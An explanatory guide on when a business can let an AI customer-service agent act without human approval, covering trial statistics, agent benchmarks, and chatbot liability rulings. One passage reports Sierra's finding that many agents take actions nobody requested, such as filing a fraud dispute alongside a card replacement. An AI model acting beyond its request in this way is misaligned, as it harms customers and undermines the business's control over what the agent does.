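Anthropic says an owner can let one of its small-business workflows run unattended "once you trust" it. The owner can choose when each workflow runs, such as every Monday or whenever a new enquiry arrives, and how often Claude asks for approval. Neither page gives a number of successful runs, so the owner has to decide how many are enough.

Suppose she reads 300 of the agent's replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a run of 300 correct replies would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). She can therefore take 1% as a 95% upper limit on the error rate. A convenient approximation for any trial of *n* items without an error is:

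upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero. The trial only makes a higher rate unlikely.

But the owner may miss some errors during her trial. If she notices only 60% of them, the 1% limit covers only the errors she would notice, and the limit on all errors is 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. At 10,000 sends a month, up to 167 messages could be wrong even though she found no errors in the trial. If she found none in a trial of 3,000 replies, that limit would fall to about 17 messages a month.

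The length of trial she needs depends on the stakes. By the earlier cost test, and ignoring the cost of delay, a review stops paying for itself once the error rate is below c ÷ (d × L), where *c* is the cost of the review, *d* the detection rate and *L* the loss from an error. A clean trial gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ (n × d). For that limit to fall below the break-even rate:

n > 3 × L ÷ c

The reviewer's detection rate cancels out of the formula. A careless reviewer makes the trial weaker evidence, but she also makes the approval step less valuable, so the shop loses less by dropping it. The owner can use the formula to decide whether her own review is worth continuing, but not to judge whether few errors reach customers.

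| Action | Loss from an error | Cost of a review | Items needed without a noticed error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a delivery | $15 | $0.375 | 120 | 3 days at 40 a day |
| $120 refund | $120 | $1 | 360 | 4 months at 3 a day |
| Email to 20,000 subscribers | $5,000 | $10 | 1,500 | 29 years at one a week |

By this standard, 300 clean refunds are not quite enough. A trial will never give the owner enough evidence for the email, or for a workflow that closes the books once a month. She can keep approving these, or limit the damage in other ways, such as sending the email to a small group first.

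The owner can also fool herself by repeating the trial. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of handling 300 items without an error. If she reruns the trial after each failure without changing anything, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A new trial makes sense only after she fixes the cause of the error.

### Rare cases and changes

The 3 ÷ n limit applies only to the mix of cases in the trial. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that many customer-service requests are straightforward but a meaningful share are difficult, for instance because the customer has several connected goals or names a fallback in case the first option isn't possible. A customer might write, "Exchange these for a size 8, but if you're out of those, refund me and keep the sandals on the order."

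Suppose the agent got all 300 refunds in the trial right, but 294 were for unworn pairs within the 30 days and only six were exceptions. Six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 39% on exceptions. The owner could reasonably let the agent pay ordinary refunds on its own but still require approval for exceptions.

Some cases won't appear in a trial at all. If one message in 1,000 mentions an injury, a trial of 300 messages has a 74% chance of containing none. A trial during a quiet week in March also won't show how the agent handles a sale with half the sizes out of stock. The owner can fill some of these gaps by running difficult old requests through the agent without sending its replies and comparing its decisions with what the shop should have done.

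A new returns policy restarts the count, because 300 correct answers about a 30-day limit don't show that the agent will apply a 14-day one. A new model also restarts it, even if the model is better on average, because it may fail on requests that the old one handled well. Instead of waiting another four months for evidence, the shop can rerun the 300 saved requests in an afternoon, as long as it also adds cases that were hard for the old model. The shop should record which model produced each reply, or it may not notice that its supplier has changed models.

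### How reliable support agents are

The best-known public test of support agents is τ-bench (tau-bench), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning part of an order. The agent gets the simulated company's policy and tools for looking up and changing its database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contained the information the customer needed, so a wrong refund counts as a failure even if the conversation was friendly.

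An agent can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time, so the benchmark also measures repeated success. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) defines pass^k as the probability that the agent completes a task in all *k* independent attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass^4 requires success in all four attempts.

Two agents that both complete 80% of tasks on average can differ in pass^4, the chance of completing the same task on all four of four attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because a company can learn which requests to keep away from it.

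The current version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, one of its developers. It adds 97 tasks set at an imaginary bank, whose rules and products fill 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead.

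| Banking tasks | First attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, best at launch in March | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later Sierra leader | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, later independent leader | 51.3% | not published |

The first two rows come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and the third from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored within a point of Qwen. The two testers may have set up their agents differently, so the rise from 37% to 51% may not all be progress.

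GPT-5.5 completed about 20 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about two all four times. Its failures therefore cluster in certain tasks, which is encouraging for a company that wants to drop approval for some types of request and keep it for others.

A shoe shop's requests are more like the benchmark's older retail and airline tasks, where Sierra says leading models routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* independently tested agents on 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out the rest because of problems such as wrong answer keys. The best agent succeeded 83.1% of the time and scored 0.77 for the consistency of its outcomes. Another agent was nearly as accurate, at 78.5%, but scored only 0.50 for consistency. Even the best agent failed roughly one task in six, far above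 the 1% or 2% failure rate at which dropping approval for refunds starts to make sense. But test designers choose difficult tasks, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will fail on a shop's ordinary messages.

In the benchmark, the agent confirms changes with the customer rather than an employee. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists messages to the simulated user, to gather information or confirm actions, among the agent's tools. The scores therefore measure how an agent performs without approval from the company. Asking the customer to confirm can stop the agent from cancelling the wrong order, but it doesn't protect the shop from a refund that breaks its policy, because a customer who asked for a $120 refund will confirm it.

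Simulated customers are also a limitation, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that they are unreliable substitutes for real ones. A real customer might send a blurred photo, lose her temper or answer a question the agent didn't ask.

Sierra found that many models make the requested change and then do something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. It also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was better at avoiding this than Opus 4.6. A shop that relies on an approval step to catch such extras would need to check for them again after each model update.

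Whether an agent can act without approval also depends on the channel. In tests reported in Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering succeeded on about 85% of tasks, while voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The voice agents often failed because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the caller. An error-free trial in chat is therefore not enough reason to let the same agent handle refunds by phone without approval.

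These scores also depend on someone competent having built the agent. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, had AI coding agents build complete customer-service agents from a business's records and a client's requirements. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while expert-written agents passed 82.2%. An owner who asks an AI to build her support agent shouldn't expect it to be as reliable as the top agents on published benchmarks.

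### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so customers could always reach a human.

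Klarna kept the assistant, though, and reports lasting success with it. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the recruitment began. All these figures come from the company, and they measure workload and repeat contact, not how often the assistant gave customers wrong answers.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it hadn't properly considered all relevant business factors, and let the workers keep their jobs.

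The dispute was about the number of calls, not the quality of the bot's answers, so it provides little evidence about the bot's error rate. It is still relevant to how a company should plan to drop approval. A manager can turn an approval step back on in a minute, but this helps only if the company still has people who know the policies and have time to review.

### When to restore approval

Before the owner stops requiring approval, she should decide what would make her require it again, because afterwards she will be tempted to explain away each bad sign. The thresholds below are examples.

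| Signal | Example for the shoe shop | What goes back on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Two in a week about wrong refunds | All refunds |
| Reversals | Staff undo more than 1% of the agent's actions in a month | The type of action they undid |
| Unusual volume | More than eight refunds in a day, when three is normal | Further refunds that day |
| Policy change | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | Refunds and answers about returns |
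| New model or supplier | The software switches to a newer model | Everything that changes data |

Complaints are the most obvious sign of the agent's mistakes, but they arrive late, and customers seldom report being overpaid. If one in ten customers who get a wrong answer complains, two complaints suggest about 20 wrong answers.

When support workers correct refunds or reinstate cancelled orders, they can reveal some of the errors that customers don't report. The software should count these corrections automatically, since workers in a hurry will fix the order and forget to report the cause. A low count is reassuring only if people are still checking the agent's work. If the error rate jumps to 5%, an owner who reads 20 of the agent's unreviewed refunds a week and notices 60% of the errors in them has a 46% chance of noticing at least one in the first week and a 91% chance within four weeks.

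An alarm for unusual volume needs a threshold that the shop won't reach every few days. If the shop averages three refunds a day and they arrive independently, it would get more than eight by chance on only one or two days a year. A sale or a faulty batch of shoes could also set off the alarm, but the owner would probably want to look at those refunds anyway.

Policy changes are the easiest to handle because the owner knows about them in advance. She should restore the approval step before the new policy takes effect and keep it until the agent passes a trial under the new rules. She can do the same for model updates if her supplier announces them in advance.

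The software should put the actions on hold before notifying the owner, since the alarm may go off at two in the morning. The hold also has to cover anything the agent has already scheduled. If the shop starts requiring approval for emails again on Friday evening but leaves Saturday's campaign in the queue, the campaign will still go out without approval.

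## Who answers for an approved message

The shoe shop is responsible to the customer for a mistake in a refund, whether its owner approves each refund or lets the agent pay it. Approval matters more inside a company, where a support worker can get the blame for a draft she barely had time to read, and in a few areas of law where a person's review changes what the company has to do.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

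The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

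Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its employees told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

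To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The correct page was not a defence, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

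Moffatt had asked for C$880. Rivers worked out that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at bereavement fares, so the loss was C$650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a better-prepared company might still argue that its contract terms protect it. Air Canada relied on its terms but never submitted them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a clear term could have protected the airline. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects an English court to reason in much the same way, but its open questions include the effect of disclaimers and how much oversight is reasonable.

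An approval step might help a company show that it took reasonable care. But if an Air Canada employee had read and approved the chatbot's answer, the airline would have been little better off, because it would have been defending an employee's false statement. The UK's CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law in the UK can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

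### Later rulings

In May 2026, a German court examined the technical arguments in more detail. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. The chatbot also gave them two other titles that don't exist.

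Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that it had learned only from the company's own accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of these arguments in its judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means that the company used to talk to customers. After a warning letter, Aesthetify had quickly switched the chatbot off, added an instruction about the word "specialist" and installed a filter to suppress it. The court took this as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot, and concluded that it could have made the same changes before launch.

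Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes. The judges answered that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would probably not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The judges did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

The court banned the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the warning letter. It also allowed an appeal. The judgment is against the doctors' company, although *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the doctors themselves as responsible. The directors would personally serve any detention a court imposed for violating the ban.

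DLA Piper sees signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. That fits Hamm better than Moffatt, which was formally a negligence case. But Rivers didn't examine how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, and the airline had told him almost nothing about it, so in practice the false answer was enough to make the airline liable.

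In another German case, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the claims themselves. Google's summaries described other businesses, so this case is less similar than the Aesthetify case to a shop describing its own returns policy.

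A Chinese court reached the opposite result on rather different facts. A man asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the app generated a reply affirming the information and promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court held in December 2025 that the promise didn't bind the app's provider. The provider had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy, and the man hadn't shown a loss.

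The shoe shop couldn't count on the same defence. The Hangzhou court stressed that nobody can check a general-purpose app's answers on every subject. The shop's agent answers questions about the shop's own prices and returns. The owner can check those answers, and she deployed the agent to answer on the business's behalf.

Some supposed rulings on chatbots are not rulings. In 2026, a Canadian BMW dealership honoured a chatbot's offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used car after the broadcaster CBC called, The Drive reported. The dealership traced the mistake to an employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot to treat the amount the customer owed as the amount the dealer would pay.

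DLA Piper had found no comparable US decision by June 2026. A California law, AB 316, already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable.

A company might instead argue that its agent had no authority to make a promise. The shop's terms would still allow 30 days, even after its agent told the customer with the sandals to take all the time she needed. But Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a statement that doesn't change a contract can still mislead someone who relies on it. The company's argument is weaker if a support worker with authority to grant exceptions approved the reply, because the customer can then also point to a person's decision.

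### The support worker's name

When a worker approves a reply drafted by Zendesk's auto assist, it goes to the customer under her name. Zendesk says the ticket's history also records any action or macro she approves as hers. Zendesk tells administrators that customers don't know auto assist took part. When auto assist drafts its next suggestion, it reads the earlier replies in the conversation, including those it wrote and she approved. If she misses a mistake in one reply, auto assist can therefore repeat it in a later suggestion as something she has already told the customer.

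The CMA advises companies to tell customers they are dealing with AI instead of a person if knowing this might affect their decisions. A worker who checks the order and chooses the outcome is dealing with the customer, even if an AI agent wrote the message. If she approves the message without checking anything, her name on it misleads the customer about how much attention the request received.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes the risk to the worker in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects a system's reputation, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system.

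One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them in a confusing situation, with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions. Elish bases her argument on a few accidents and how people explained them afterwards, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

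A support worker who has 45 seconds to review each draft partly fits the pattern. She has more control over a single reply than the pilots had over their situation, because nothing goes out until she clicks and she can reject any draft. But at that pace she handles 80 drafts an hour, or 560 in seven hours. Opening and reading an order record can take 20 to 30 seconds, which leaves about 20 for the customer's message, the draft and the policy.

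If 2% of the drafts are wrong, she gets about 11 wrong ones a day. If she catches a third of them, as the doctors did in the experiment with patient messages, seven or eight go out under her name. A customer complains about one, and the log shows who approved it and when. Her colleague at the next desk has probably approved about as many wrong drafts, so which of them gets into trouble depends mostly on whose customer complained.

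Still, if no particular person approves a message, everyone on the team can assume that someone else checked it. The company also needs someone who can explain what she saw and why she approved it. Accountability can improve checking too, since people in Skitka's flight simulation made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. A worker who had plenty of time, saw a $210 refund on a $120 order and approved the message anyway shouldn't be able to blame the AI that wrote it, the way Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

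Elish objects to blaming people for what they couldn't control, which doesn't rule out naming the approver. A company can record who approved each reply and still ask, when something goes wrong, what that person could have done about it.

The reviewer needs enough time to check each draft properly. If a proper check of a refund takes two minutes, she can check 30 an hour, and a manager who sets a target of 80 an hour has decided that she won't check most of them properly. She also needs the order record, the current policy and the source of the draft. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for an attachment that auto assist doesn't let her preview.

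The person who approves a message needs authority as much as she needs time. She should be able to reject a draft, change an amount in it or ask a colleague without falling behind. If her bonus depends on how many tickets she closes, every careful check costs her money. If a mistake gets through under those conditions, the company should look for the person who was best placed to prevent it.

| Mistake in the approved message | Who should answer for it inside the company |
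|---|---|
| The refund doesn't match the order record | The worker, if she had the record and time to open it |
| The draft follows an outdated returns procedure | Whoever maintains the procedures |
| A macro sends the wrong attachment, which she couldn't preview | The administrator who set up the macro |
| Reviewers miss errors because they have 45 seconds per draft | The manager who set the pace |

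In the one-person shoe shop, the owner is all four. A manager is unlikely to blame her unfairly, but she can still blame her own carelessness for a problem with the setup. If she missed a wrong refund because the card in her inbox didn't show the return date, adding the date will help more than trying to concentrate harder.

### Published text in the EU

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, a company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it. The company is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. These rules apply from 2 August 2026.

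The discount email and a reply to one customer almost certainly fall outside this duty, since 20% off sandals isn't a matter of public interest and the reply isn't published. A public notice that a batch of children's shoes contains a toxic dye, or a blog post about working conditions in shoe factories, could come closer to falling under it. If an agent drafted the notice and the owner checked it and took responsibility for publishing it, the shop could leave out the AI label.

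The exception covers only text. Article 50(4) also requires disclosure of deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI picture of a well-known athlete in the shop's sandals would probably need a label even if the owner had approved it. (It could also get her into trouble with the athlete.)

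The European Commission has been preparing a voluntary code of practice on labelling and plans to have the final version in mid-2026. Under the first draft, from December 2025, companies that rely on the text exception would document their review, including who held editorial responsibility and when they approved the final version. A record that someone clicked "publish" would be weak evidence of that review, so a company should save the text with the approval and check what the final code requires.

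### Financial advertising in the US

For US brokerage firms, by contrast, approval is a duty rather than an exemption from one. Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires a suitably qualified registered principal to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them or files them with FINRA, whichever comes first. A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA for that role, so an ordinary support worker can't approve them.

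A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A newsletter to 20,000 clients qualifies, so a principal must approve it, whether an employee or an agent wrote it. An answer to one client's question is normally correspondence, which the firm must supervise but doesn't have to approve individually. Some retail communications are exempt from approval, including those that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

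If an agent sends the same paragraph about a bond fund to 30 clients who asked similar questions in one month, the firm may have produced a retail communication rather than correspondence without noticing. AI-written sentences in a mass email are even harder to supervise, because a principal who approves only the template hasn't read what the model adds later, which might include a promised return.

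The firm must also keep the principal's name and the date of approval, so this is a named approval. Her qualification gives her some standing to refuse a message, but it doesn't give her more time to review it. FINRA began a broad review of its rules in 2025, so a firm should check the current text before designing an approval step around these categories.

### Decisions that need more than a click

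Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

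Most support replies are nowhere near this threshold. Telling a customer where her parcel is has no legal effect, and a wrong answer about sandal sizes is only annoying. Refusing a $120 refund is less clear because it concerns a legal claim, but the refusal doesn't remove the customer's right to the money, and the amount is small for most people. Closing an account is more serious if it cuts a customer off from her savings or an online marketplace seller off from her income. Refusing credit is one of the GDPR's examples of a decision that meets the threshold.

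Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if a person's involvement is only a token gesture, such as a single click. To take the decision outside Article 22, the person must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after getting unfavourable information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance.

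This could apply to an agent that prepares account closures. Suppose a payments company's agent gives each suspicious account a fraud score, and reviewers close nearly every account that scores above 90. The company can't safely rely on a person having clicked "close". Its position would be much stronger if it could show what the reviewers examined before they agreed with the score.

In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered a similar case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court wasn't persuaded that their review was more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

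The UK has since written the test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, are looser than the EU's in one respect. They allow most significant automated decisions as long as the company tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. A UK company whose reviewers approve decisions without considering them therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has if it treats their clicks as meaningful involvement and leaves out the safeguards.

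A reviewer is meaningfully involved in closing an account only if she can see the transactions behind the fraud score and any explanation the customer has given, and is free to keep the account open even when the score is high. If the payments company closes 20 accounts a day, reviewing each for 45 seconds takes 15 minutes. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take three hours and 20 minutes, which is not much time for 20 decisions that could cut people off from their money.
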